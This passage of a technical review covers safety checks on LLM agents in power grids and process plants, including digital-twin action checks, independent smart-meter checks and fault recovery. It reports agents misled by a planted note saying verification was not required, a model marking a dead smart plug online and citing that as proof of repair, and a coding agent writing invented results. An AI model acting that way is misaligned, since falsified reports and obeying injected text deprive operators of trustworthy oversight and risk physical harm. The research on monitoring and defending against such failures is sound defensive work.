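**Physical-consistency checks** compare measurements that a physical law connects. Suppose a chiller draws 200 kilowatts of electricity and cools 50 kilograms of water per second from 12 °C to 7 °C. It removes about 1,050 kilowatts of heat (50 × 4.2 × 5, where 4.2 is the heat capacity of water), or about five units of heat per unit of electricity, which is normal for a large chiller. If the outlet reading is stale and shows 11 °C, the calculated heat falls to 210 kilowatts and the ratio to about one,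 which is far too low. Both temperatures would pass a range check. The consistency check cannot determine whether the sensor or the chiller is at fault, but it can stop the agent from treating the reading as good.

Grid operators use the same idea in the statistical tests that accompany state estimation. These tests are weak on lines with few sensors, as in the solar example, and an attacker can construct false data that passes them. *GridAnchor* (2026) adds that the tests are meant to detect bad measurements, whereas an agent can also make a false claim based on good ones. The agent's own figures therefore need checking too.

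### Warning the agent is not enough

When a check fails, the program can warn the agent or withhold the value. Dip and colleagues compared these options by asking agents to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions. A lasting fault made the service return a wrong count. With no protection, seven open models answered wrongly in 74.0% of faulted runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 in 70.2%.

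The check tested whether the number of urgent alarms plus the number of non-urgent alarms equaled the total. If a service with 500 alarms ignores the filter, it returns 500 for both queries, and the fault is visible because the sum is 1,000 instead of 500.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, seven open models |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
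| Withhold the value | 1.7% |

The warning alone had almost no effect. In a related test, agents reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs where they received a warning, and many mentioned the warning in their answer. Noticing a fault therefore protects less than Kraishan's detection rates suggest. Allowing agents to give no answer greatly reduced errors on average, but error rates ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the value kept the error rate at or below 4% for every model and did not reduce accuracy when the tools worked.

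The check was less effective on nine real databases, where the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation. It cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. The protected agent rarely found the right answer another way, so it usually reported that it could not determine the count. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, it answered only 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. A plant that withholds doubtful data this way needs a person available to handle the unanswered tasks.

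## Wrong measurements and records, and checks on the agent's actions

Data checks like those above catch values that are too old or physically impossible, but they will usually miss a voltage that is wrong by half a percent or a record that puts a solar plant on the wrong wire. Operators therefore also need an action check, which examines the command the agent proposes.

### Simulating an action before it happens

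The usual way to check an agent's action is to run the proposed command on a digital twin and apply fixed rules to the result. If the predicted state breaks no limit, the command goes to the equipment. Otherwise, the agent tries again or a person takes over.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built such a check for process plants. In one of their simulations, a chemical reactor gradually loses its ability to shed heat, until opening the coolant valve further no longer helps. The agent proposes new targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow. The twin simulates them with the fault present, and ordinary code checks the operating limits, the recovery time and how fast the valves would have to move. One of the proposals that passed these checks was to reduce the inflow, which lowered both the heat from the reaction and the plant's output. If the agent uses up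 its five retries, a fixed fallback takes over.

GPT-4.1 mini found an acceptable action in 28 of 30 reactor runs, and GPT-4o mini in 23. When the cooling valve jammed nearly closed, GPT-4o mini succeeded in only four of ten runs, and retrying never turned a rejected proposal into an acceptable one. So the check can block a bad action, but the agent still has to find an acceptable one. The digital twin can also test actions only against faults that someone has already modelled, and Vyas and colleagues assume that it represents the plant accurately.

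Other checks enforce procedure. Mylonas and colleagues ran four language models 1,416 times in the Greek control-room design, and no run broke the outer layer's rules on approved tools, step limits and operator approval. Without the layer, the same model went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that required it. But a command can follow all these rules and still overload a line, so grid designs add a physical check.

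### TwinGridShield

Rafy tested a physical check, TwinGridShield, on a simulated grid with 14 buses and 20 branches. An agent may ask to change a generator's output, disconnect a branch, cut some customers' load or do nothing. The release rule is

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f̂(x, a) is the state the twin predicts after the action, and S is the set of safe states. Each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so a command is sent only when both conditions are true. In a safe state, the grid is connected, no branch carries more than its rating, the generators are within their limits, and load cuts stay within a fixed limit.

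A random program, not a language model, proposed the actions in this test. Rafy set it to pick an unsafe action 84% of the time, to imitate an agent misled by malicious text. In 500 such trials, it proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check of the command's format let all 421 through, because a dangerous command can be correctly formatted. A filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through, and its typical check took less than a millisecond.

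That zero shows only that the software works as designed, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions counted as unsafe. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment, in which the twin's data are wrong, as the main test of robustness. These are the shares of truly unsafe actions that the check allowed:

| Size of error | Load readings too high or too low by up to this much | True branch ratings below the recorded ones by this much |
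|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

In the bottom right cell, recorded line ratings are 25% too high, so a line with a true rating of 80 megawatts is recorded as 100. An action that puts 90 megawatts on that line passes the check but overloads it by 10 megawatts.

Errors in the load readings did less harm because they partly cancelled out, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. Rafy also lowered every rating on the grid at once, which is a harsher test than a database with a few wrong entries. However, the simplified calculation leaves out voltage, which is the limit that matters in the solar release task.

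### How often records are wrong

Wrong equipment ratings can go undetected for long periods, according to *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022), a review by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. Often nobody has compared the records with the equipment on site, either at installation or after a storm repair. A rating that is too low leads to unnecessary interventions, while one that is too high can destroy the equipment or shorten its life.

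NERC still listed inaccurate facility ratings as a grid risk in 2026. *Facility Ratings Internal Controls* (Braun and Huey, 2026) illustrates one cause with three switches, two rated at 1,200 amperes and one at 2,000. If a clerk merges them into a single entry of 2,000 amperes, the recorded rating is 67% too high for the two lower-rated switches.

Records of local distribution grids may be worse. *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (Ali, Raeisi and colleagues, 2025) checked the database of an operator with 1,100 substations and found errors in 62% of its networks. In 13% of them, the recorded layout had a problem, such as a loop where there should be none. Many of the other errors were gaps, such as missing cable lengths, which the team filled with a fixed value. A simulator can then run without reporting an error, even though some of its inputs are guesses.

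Errors in customers' recorded phases are common too. In *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries* (2019), Blakely and Reno identified phases from smart meter voltages, since meters on the same phase register the same small ups and downs. On one feeder (a local distribution line and its branches) in the north-eastern United States, the identified phase differed from the utility's records for about 9% of customers, even though the utility had already put extra effort into cleaning up those records. On two other feeders the figure was about 18%, although the researchers checked those results less thoroughly.

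These errors also affect state estimation. In tests of a new estimator described in *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026), wrong phases reduced accuracy more than wrong line data did.

### Shared evidence

If an agent and its check both take a power line's rating from the same faulty record, their agreement is not evidence that the rating is correct. A second language model reviewing the agent's work would have the same problem if it used the same database. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they guard against it by giving a protective system its own sensors.

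Qianxue Xia measured the problem in November 2026 on the solar release task described at the start. The simulation has two versions of the line, a standard 123-bus test feeder. One is the true grid, which is hidden from both the agent and the check. The other is the operator's twin, which depends on the records, the measurements and the solar plants' reports. After each decision, a hidden evaluator applies the approved release to the true grid and tests whether any voltage exceeds 1.05 times nominal.

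Xia generated 1,654 requests, all close to the limit. The unsafe ones would push the highest voltage to between 1.0505 and 1.065, and the safe ones to between 1.04 and 1.0495. The ordinary check simulates the release on the twin and runs two statistical tests for bad measurements. With accurate data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. With false telemetry from the solar plants, it approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests.

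A stricter limit works badly here. Lowering the limit by 0.5% still let 71% of the unsafe requests through and blocked 51% of the safe ones. Lowering it by 1% blocked every safe request and still let 22% of the unsafe ones through. Requesting the solar plants' voltages again did not help either, because the second answer came from the same false source.

### A check with its own meters

Xia's alternative reads four smart meters that report through a separate channel. After the ordinary check has approved a request, it tests this inequality at each meter j:

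yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max + τ

Here yⱼ is the meter's voltage reading, Δv̂ⱼ is the rise that the twin predicts there, V_max is the limit of 1.05, and τ is a tolerance, set to zero in the main test. If the inequality fails at any of the four meters, the check rejects the request and passes it to a human operator.

In the earlier example, the estimated starting voltage was 1.036, the true one was 1.042 and the predicted rise was 0.010. If a nearby meter reads 1.041, the new check adds the predicted rise to that reading instead of to the false estimate, gets 1.041 + 0.010 = 1.051 and rejects the release.

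Meter error limits how well this works. If the meter reads 0.3% low, at 1.039, the sum is 1.049 and the release goes ahead, although the voltage will reach 1.052. A meter that reads high can block safe requests. A line that starts at 1.038 would end at 1.048, but the request is rejected if the meter reads 1.041.

The full version of the check adds a trial release, explained below. These are the results for the main variants:

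| Check | Unsafe approved, false telemetry | Unsafe approved, wrong phase | Safe rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Solar plants asked again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Inequality at four meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Trial release only | 94% | 21% | 3% |
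| Inequality and trial release | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The full check approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under false telemetry, and none that would have ended more than 0.5% over the limit. The percentages are based on 147 unsafe requests with false telemetry, 98 with a wrong phase and 148 safe requests, so a difference of one or two points means little.

The same four readings are much less useful if the check only compares them with the estimate. In the example, the meter and the estimate differ by 0.005, less than twice the meter's typical error of 0.003, so a comparison would probably raise no alarm. Adding the predicted rise to the reading avoids this problem because the check then tests whether the line will exceed its limit.

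Another option is to feed the readings into the state estimator with the other data. When Xia set both methods to reject safe requests equally often, this approach approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the inequality. The estimator combines the meter readings with the false reports, and the four readings typically corrected only 16% of the error in its estimate. Giving the solar plants' reports much less weight cut the share of unsafe requests approved to about 10%, statistically indistinguishable from the inequality's rate. That version requires the operator to know in advance which source to distrust, but it did better than the inequality when only one aggregator's reports were false.

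With more meters, the check approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. With one meter, it approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%, because every extra reading is another chance for meter error to push a reading across the limit. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the inequality's false rejections fell from 36% to 9%, and its unsafe approvals fell from 4.0% to 1.4%.

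Xia then let the simulated attacker tailor the false data to each check. The first version of the independent check approved 87% of unsafe requests, because its twin still used the plants' own reports to predict the rise. After Xia changed the twin to start from the export caps the operator had set, the check approved 20%. With the same change, the version that fed the meters into the estimator approved 78%. So independent meters are not enough if another input to the check comes from the suspect source.

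### When the plant is on the wrong phase

Suppose the records place a solar plant on phase A, but a crew connected it to phase B years ago. The twin predicts a rise of 0.010 on phase A, so the check adds this to the phase A meter reading of 1.036 and gets 1.046. The rise actually occurs on phase B, from 1.043 to 1.053. The meters are accurate, but the check has added the rise to the wrong phase's readings. The list that assigns meters to phases comes from the same records, so the meters are not fully independent of those records.

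The trial release can expose this error. After half of the release, the reading on phase A should have risen by 0.005, but it has barely risen, so the check rejects the rest. A meter that always reads slightly high doesn't affect the measured rise, because its error is the same before and after.

Random error matters more. Xia gives each reading a random error of 0.1%, so the difference between two readings varies by about 0.0014. A missing rise of 0.005 is 3.5 times that variation, so it stands out. But if half of the release might break the limit, the check uses only a quarter. The missing rise is then 0.0025, less than twice the variation, and the check can easily fail to detect it.

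With both tests in place, unsafe approvals under phase errors fell from 42% to 12%. The check also rejected 30% of the safe requests in these cases. Xia counts these rejections as correct because the twin was wrong and somebody needed to look at it. For lines with wrongly recorded electrical properties, unsafe approvals fell from 24% to 10%.

Large errors were easier to detect. When the records showed a section of the line connected to the wrong place, the ordinary check's bad-data tests blocked every request, safe or unsafe, and would keep blocking the safe ones until somebody corrected the records.

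### How Claude models handled the task

The results so far apply to any source of requests, including a simple script. Xia also gave the task to three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models had the seven tools described earlier, each of which labelled the source of its data. There were 50 requests with accurate data, 50 with false telemetry and 50 with phase errors. The false-telemetry requests came in two variants, one of which distorted the estimate as little as possible.

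Xia expected the agents to fail as the ordinary check did, because their tools gave them the same estimate and twin. A script that relied on both approved every unsafe request with false telemetry. The language models caused no violation in 174 such requests, even with no enforced check. They read the smart meters in 89–100% of runs, found that the voltages were higher than estimated, and then reduced, rejected or escalated the release. The 174 requests consist of 29 different requests, each in two variants and with three models, which limits the strength of this evidence.

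This result is better than the earlier findings on quiet faults would suggest. The tools probably explain part of it, since they offered a second source of evidence and showed where each number came from. Other agents have done worse even when they had evidence of their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68 failed runs contained information that contradicted the agent's mistake before the failure showed. The agents acted on it in only seven runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued anyway. That study looked only at failures, so it can't show how often such evidence prevents one. But *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which let agents query an independent audit source, also found that getting the evidence did not ensure the right action.

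The models' caution meant that, on safe requests with accurate data, they carried out only 68–76% of the release, mostly because they approved only part of it. The trusting script combined with Xia's independent check carried out 96%, but it let through one or two of the 29 unsafe requests in each false-telemetry variant. For a task this narrow, an operator might reasonably prefer the script.

The models were also inconsistent about checking. In runs that included the aggregator's note that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve, all at the requesting plants and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus ignored the note. Hostile messages can also work over a longer exchange. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of LLM operators in a simulated nuclear control room lost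 a critical safety function in 8.7–12.1% of attack sessions, depending on the model.

Phase errors led Haiku to cause violations in four of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet in one and Opus in none. With the independent check's rules in the prompt, the counts were one, four and two, differences that could be due to chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly caused six violations. Rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the statistical tests in the real check, so an agent can obey them and still approve a dangerous release.

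Checking also carried some risk. In seven of the 1,027 runs in which an agent tried out part of a release, the trial itself pushed the voltage over the limit, by at most 0.07%.

### What enforcement added

Xia next applied the independent check to the decisions the agents had already made without it. Across all the false-telemetry runs, including those with the note, none of the 261 unsafe requests now ended in a violation. With phase errors, one of 69 did. The check removed seven of the eight violations and added none, while reducing safe release by at most four percentage points. This reduction was small because the agents were already careful.

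In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet received the check as a tool. In one version, using it was optional. In the other, the grid accepted an approval only with a token showing that the check had passed the exact export caps being approved.

| | Violations, check optional | Violations, check required |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that always uses the check | 11 of 164 | 11 of 164 |
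| Script that never uses it | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Requiring the check did not reduce the agents' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. Haiku already used the check in 93% of runs when it was optional, and Sonnet used it in all of them. Apart from one trial release that went slightly over the limit, every violation came from a release that the check had mistakenly approved, and requiring agents to use the check does not correct its mistakes.

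Nearly all of those mistakes involved phase errors, and trial size made a large difference. Of the 135 proposals that passed a quarter-size trial, 44 were unsafe, compared with one of the 119 that passed a half-size trial. A larger trial or a second meter reading would therefore probably prevent more violations than a stricter rule for the agents.

The last row of the table shows that the token requirement stopped violations by a script that never consulted the check. The script caused 72 violations when it could act freely and none when it needed a token, though it then released no solar power. An operator can't be sure that the next model version, or the same model after reading a persuasive note, will be as careful as Haiku and Sonnet were here. With the requirement, safe release was five percentage points lower for Haiku and two points lower for Sonnet, but these differences could be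 due to chance.

### How far the results apply

All of Xia's results come from snapshots of one simulated feeder, so load and sunshine did not change during a decision. Xia alone designed the check, the simulated attacks and the agents' tools, so one favourable choice could affect every comparison. The language models came from one company, and the attacker in those tests did not adapt to them. When Xia set the thresholds to reject 10% of safe requests on half of the cases, they rejected 15–18% on the other half.

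The requests are close to the limit by design, which raises both error rates. In everyday operation, many releases would leave the voltage well below 1.05, so a small error in the estimate would not change the decision. False rejections would also be rarer, since the inequality rejected 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those that would end between 0.75% and 1% below it. An operator would need to know how close its own requests usually come to the limit before using either the 95% or the 22% to plan staffing.

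Xia suggests running the independent check only on requests with a small predicted margin, since reading meters on demand takes minutes. But the predicted margin comes from the shared estimate, so false telemetry could make a dangerous request appear not to need a check. It would be safer to choose which requests to check using something the solar plants don't report, such as the size of the release.

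Meters also can't reveal some errors, such as a recorded line rating that is too high, so the independent evidence has to come from someone who inspects the equipment. NERC recommends that this person not be the one who maintains the ratings, and gives the example of inspecting 20% of sites each year. On that schedule, an agent and the check on its actions could both rely on a wrong rating for up to five years, unless the operator inspects the riskiest equipment first.

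## Recovery after faults and outages

Action checks stop many bad commands, but some still get through, and pumps and networks fail whatever the agent does. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that process plants still rely heavily on operators to bring equipment back to a correct state, especially when a fault falls outside the plant's programmed responses.

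Recovery has six steps. Suppose the pump that feeds a cooling-water tank trips:

1. Notice the fault, here from a falling water level.
2. Stop further harm by reducing the flow out of the tank before it runs dry.
3. Find out what has already happened. The standby pump may have started by itself, or an earlier start command may have gone through.
4. Choose another route, such as using the standby pump or running the process more slowly.
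5. Restore the level and flow to their targets.
6. Confirm the result with an independent reading. A "running" signal may show only that the motor has power, while a flow meter shows whether water is moving.

Agents often miss faults that produce no error message, as described earlier. Most of the studies below start with a fault the agent already knows about, so they mainly test the steps after detection.

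### Commands that half succeed

A command can take effect even though its reply never arrives, as with the solar export caps. If an agent's command to open a valve by a further 10% times out after the valve has moved, repeating the command opens it by another 10% and may overfill the tank. Specifying the valve's final position in the command avoids this, but an instruction such as "add 50 litres of acid" is harder to make safe.

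*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a remedy for this problem, a program placed between the agent and its tools. After an unclear result, the program waits, reads the current state and decides whether the action is done, not done or still uncertain. It repeats the action only if the reading shows that it was not done. Each attempt also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request.

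The test used a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each task, method and fault level. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. These are the results at the highest fault level, where the probability of a timeout after the request had gone out was 35%:

| | Repeat without checking | Check before repeating |
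|---|---|---|
| Customer task: runs with a duplicate action | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice task: runs with a duplicate action | 76% | 20% |
| Customer task: success | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice task: success | 96% | 100% |

The prompt for the first method told the agent to repeat failed calls without checking, so the figures measure the effects of blind retries, not what an agent would do if left to decide. In the customer task, a run can also succeed even if the customer receives a duplicate message, because the published success condition covers the account's status but not the number of messages.

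In a separate test on the customer task, most of the benefit came from checking. A version that checked but never repeated an action succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full version and 58% and 42% for blind retries.

If SCADA polls a valve once a minute, a reading taken just after a command may show the old position and prompt an unnecessary repeat. The program should therefore wait for a measurement with a later timestamp than the command, and hand over to a person if none arrives.

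### How the agent receives the error

An agent should repeat some failed calls, correct others, and end the attempt when it is refused permission. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in *Same Error, Different Recovery* and found that an agent's choice among these responses depends partly on where the error appears in the conversation.

When a tool call fails, the error normally comes back as the tool's result. In the first experiment, which returned errors this way, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the correct response. When the researchers instead removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note added to the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

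Removing the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models, which kept calling the tool after permanent errors. Even with "Do not call any tool again" added, Llama 3.1 8B stopped in none of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new user message after the failed call. Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added.

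Most of these notes also told the model what to do next, so the scores partly measure how well it follows advice. The advice is right only if the software recognises the type of error. On ToolMaze, a public benchmark with injected tool failures, the software's rules gave the right advice for only 30% of explicit errors and the wrong advice for 4%. The success rate on those errors still rose by 14 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. A version given the exact type of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On the tasks from Kraishan's study of loud and quiet faults, the notes made no measurable difference.

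The notes also reduced invented results in a small test with a coding agent that was denied access to data. The agent wrote a results file anyway in five of 12 runs without a note, but reported the problem every time when it had one.

In a plant, tools should label their errors, because an agent can respond better to "controller busy, no command sent" than to "error 503". An agent can't tell from "temporary failure" whether a valve has already moved. Woo and colleagues warn against advising a retry unless the call only reads data or the system can block duplicates.

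### Self-healing orchestrators

The orchestrator is the ordinary program that runs the agent's loop. A self-healing orchestrator classifies each failure and applies a matching remedy. It waits and retries after a timeout, repairs the arguments of a rejected call, or fetches new data when the data it has are stale. If it runs out of attempts, it gives a partial answer, stops or escalates to a person.

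Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared this approach with simpler ones on 100 tasks. In the main test, it completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for plain retries. It also made about 45% more calls to tools, models and checks. A second test limited every method to the same number of recovery attempts:

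| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| New plan from the start | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Plain retries | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The advantage is largest when there is time for only one attempt, as could well happen in a plant heading for a shutdown. It almost disappears with five attempts.

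However, these tests used scripts instead of a language model as the agent, and the same authors wrote the faults and the remedies. In a small test where a live model ran the tools, all three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so that test shows no gain in success.

Another part of the study replaced correct tool results with plausible wrong ones. Self-healing with a verifier let none of them through, while methods without a verifier returned a wrong answer in 13% to 18% of runs. But the verifier used the benchmark's own success criteria, and an operator with such a reliable description of the right answer would have much less need for the agent.

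### Planning a way out of a plant fault

When equipment has failed, retrying a call doesn't help, and the agent has to plan a different way to run the plant. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) proposed a cycle in which an agent writes a plan, a simulation tests it, and a rejected plan goes back to the agent with the reason for the rejection.

Their first test reduced the plant to a map of operating states, such as filling, heating and draining, and the permitted moves between them. The agent had to find a route from a fault state to normal operation. It could revise a rejected route up to five times. The researchers generated 20 random maps at each of ten sizes, from 4 to 25 states. Averaged over the sizes, the results were:

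| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within five revisions | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 61% | 2.1 |

An ordinary route-finding algorithm solves this puzzle perfectly, and the maps contain no temperatures, flows or delays. The result mainly shows that a capable model can use specific feedback to correct a plan. Weaker models often can't, and several of them proposed routes that the check had already rejected, despite instructions not to.

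The second test used real hardware: two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. Each decision took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 in a simulation. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model revised its plan, so its information went out of date and it needed more revisions. A conventional PID controller kept the temperature closer to the target, with an average error of 0.76 degrees compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5.

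In the 2026 version, whose reactor tests appear in the previous section, Vyas and colleagues also simulated a mixing plant with four tanks. GPT-4.1 mini recovered from all 50 faults without revising a plan, and GPT-4o mini recovered from 41. When GPT-4o mini needed to revise a plan, it always succeeded for three of the five fault types, but in only 44% of runs for a worn pump and 33% for a faulty sensor. With the worn pump, more attempts did little to help because the model kept switching on the main pump although the chosen plan left it off.

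### Preventing plant shutdowns

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, November 2026) reports a much larger simulation, of an acetone plant in 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The agent could start standby pumps, reduce the feed or change set points, but it could not override the safety system. It had up to four attempts at each decision.

When GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes and nothing checked its proposals, the plant stopped in nine scenarios. Checking the proposals with a digital twin reduced this to five, as did checking them against fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure. Using a second call to the same model as a judge raised the number to 11. Llama 3.2 3B followed a similar pattern in a slightly different setup, with 13 stops unchecked, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with a judge. Each scenario ran only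 once per setup, so a difference of two stops could be chance, but neither result supports letting a model approve its own recovery plan.

In four scenarios, a condenser had lost most of its cooling, and the researchers found no single permitted action that would have prevented a stop. Operators who score an agent's recoveries need to identify such cases first, because the right response to them is an orderly shutdown.

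The digital twin matched the simulated plant exactly, which no real twin does with a real plant. The researchers also paused the plant while the agent was thinking. That pause matters because the plant stopped within about seven minutes when the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column failed. In a separate test, the monitoring program took two minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave about five for the agent to plan, revise and act, and for the standby pump to take effect.

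### A power outage in a smart home

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tracks agents through an entire outage, including the preparation. The agents had more than 90 tools and ran a simulated home through Home Assistant, a widely used open-source program. The home's electric car doubled as a backup battery.

The agents got four hours, one hour or no warning of a power outage. Before the outage, they were supposed to charge the car. During it, they had to keep critical devices running and save battery power. When power returned, some devices came back switched off, with wrong settings or not at all, and the agents had to restore them, critical ones first. The study tested nine models with 15 sets of starting conditions, three warning times and two prompts, for a total of 810 runs.

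These are the results with the first prompt. All columns except the first are averages over the three warning times:

| Model | Charge added with 4 hours' warning (points) | Critical demand met | Battery left | Device status correct | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34 | 93% | 15% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40 | 84% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 96% | 8% | 84% | 82% |
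| GPT-5 mini | 38 | 96% | 16% | 99% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 93% | 9% | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 95% | 7% | 86% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 92% | 7% | 75% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 20 | 93% | 7% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5 nano | 20 | 93% | 6% | 39% | 20% |

The two best models repaired over 90% of the faults, and the weakest repaired only 20%. The models differed much less on critical demand, so those figures would be a poor guide to which agent can restore the home afterwards.

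With four hours' warning of an outage, six models added 20 percentage points of charge to the car's battery, which is probably what it would have gained without them. In one run, the default settings took the battery from 28% to 49%, while the highest settings would have reached 69%. Longer warnings made a large difference for the models that used them. With GPT-5 mini, the battery had 37% left after an outage with four hours' warning, 9% with one hour's and 2% with none. The study treats 30% as the reserve a household needs to evacuate by car.

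The score measures critical demand in power, so it can hide dangerous decisions. The critical devices included water heaters and CPAP machines, which help people breathe during sleep. A CPAP machine uses so little electricity that switching it off would barely change the score.

The transcripts show several ways in which the agents failed:

- **Inaction.** gpt-oss-120b wrote that the car needed charging but did not charge it, because it wrongly concluded that it had no suitable tool.
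- **Unchecked assumptions.** The same model left the car charger off after the outage because its own notes said this was normal. It did not look at the device's history.
- **Trouble with tools.** Gemma 4 26B sent a list of devices to a tool that accepts one at a time, and succeeded on the third attempt.
- **Role drift.** GPT-5 nano treated a disaster alert as a software fault and started writing a bug report.
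- **Switching off a critical load.** gpt-oss-20b turned off the fridge, although its label said it was critical.
- **False confirmation.** A smart plug for a television did not reconnect. GPT-5 mini sent a message that marked the plug as online, then used that status as proof of the repair.

The last failure is the most worrying for industrial use. The agent changed the record instead of the device, so any other program that reads the record would treat a dead plug as working. If the device were a pump, operators might stop looking for the fault. An agent should therefore not have permission to write the status values used to check its work.

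The study gives examples of these failures but no counts. It used simulated devices and a single test home. The cloud models stayed connected, but a real outage could cut off the internet. Qwen3.8 needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, so it could run on a home computer with battery power.

### More battery, less critical power

The second prompt came from GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically using trial runs. It worked with 38 synthetic homes, separate from the test home, and produced a longer prompt with more detailed instructions. Six models changed clearly in the same way:

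| Model | Critical demand met | Battery left | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% | 94% → 94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% → 77% | 15% → 20% | 96% → 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% → 85% | 16% → 20% | 81% → 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% → 87% | 7% → 15% | 56% → 29% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96% → 88% | 8% → 18% | 82% → 85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 93% → 89% | 6% → 8% | 20% → 13% |

The agents saved battery but supplied less power to critical devices. When given no warning, Qwen3.8 met 47% of critical demand, down from 75%. This is an improvement if the household needs to drive away, but not if it needs to keep medical equipment running. A person has to set that priority before the optimisation starts, and minimum service for critical devices should be a fixed limit.

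A longer prompt can also cause new errors. The optimised prompt told agents not to charge the car while it was powering the home, but DeepSeek applied this rule after the power had returned and never resumed charging.

### What to measure

The share of faults repaired does not show how long the repairs took or what went wrong in the meantime. An operator needs four measures:

- **Time to detect:** from the start of the fault until the agent or a monitoring program flags it.
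- **Time to restore:** from the start of the fault until an independent reading confirms normal operation.
- **Harm done meanwhile:** for example, lost production, critical devices without power or duplicate commands.
- **Share of false recoveries:** the share of reported recoveries in which the equipment is not back to normal.

If an agent reports 100 repaired pumps and five are still down, the share of false recoveries is 5%. As with fabricated answers, nobody will know to check those five.

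| Study | Time to detect | Time to restore | Harm done meanwhile | False recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz, acetone plant | 1 to 8.5 minutes for four faults | No | Plant stops, money lost | No |
| Vyas and colleagues, mixing plant | No | Computing time only, 33 to 41 seconds | No | No |
| Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez | No | No | Unmet critical demand, battery used | One example |
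| Mansoor and colleagues | No | No | Duplicate actions | No |
| Woo and colleagues | No | No | Needless calls | Invented results in the coding test |
| Babu and Agrawal | No | Simulated delay only | No | Wrong answers returned as successes |

None of the studies reports how long physical equipment took to return to normal. In the smart-home study, the prompt for the repair phase gave the agent the times when the power failed and came back, so the agent did not have to detect the outage. The financial losses reported for the acetone plant mostly reflect the number of stops, because a fixed charge of $20,000 per stop accounts for about 90% of the loss without an agent.

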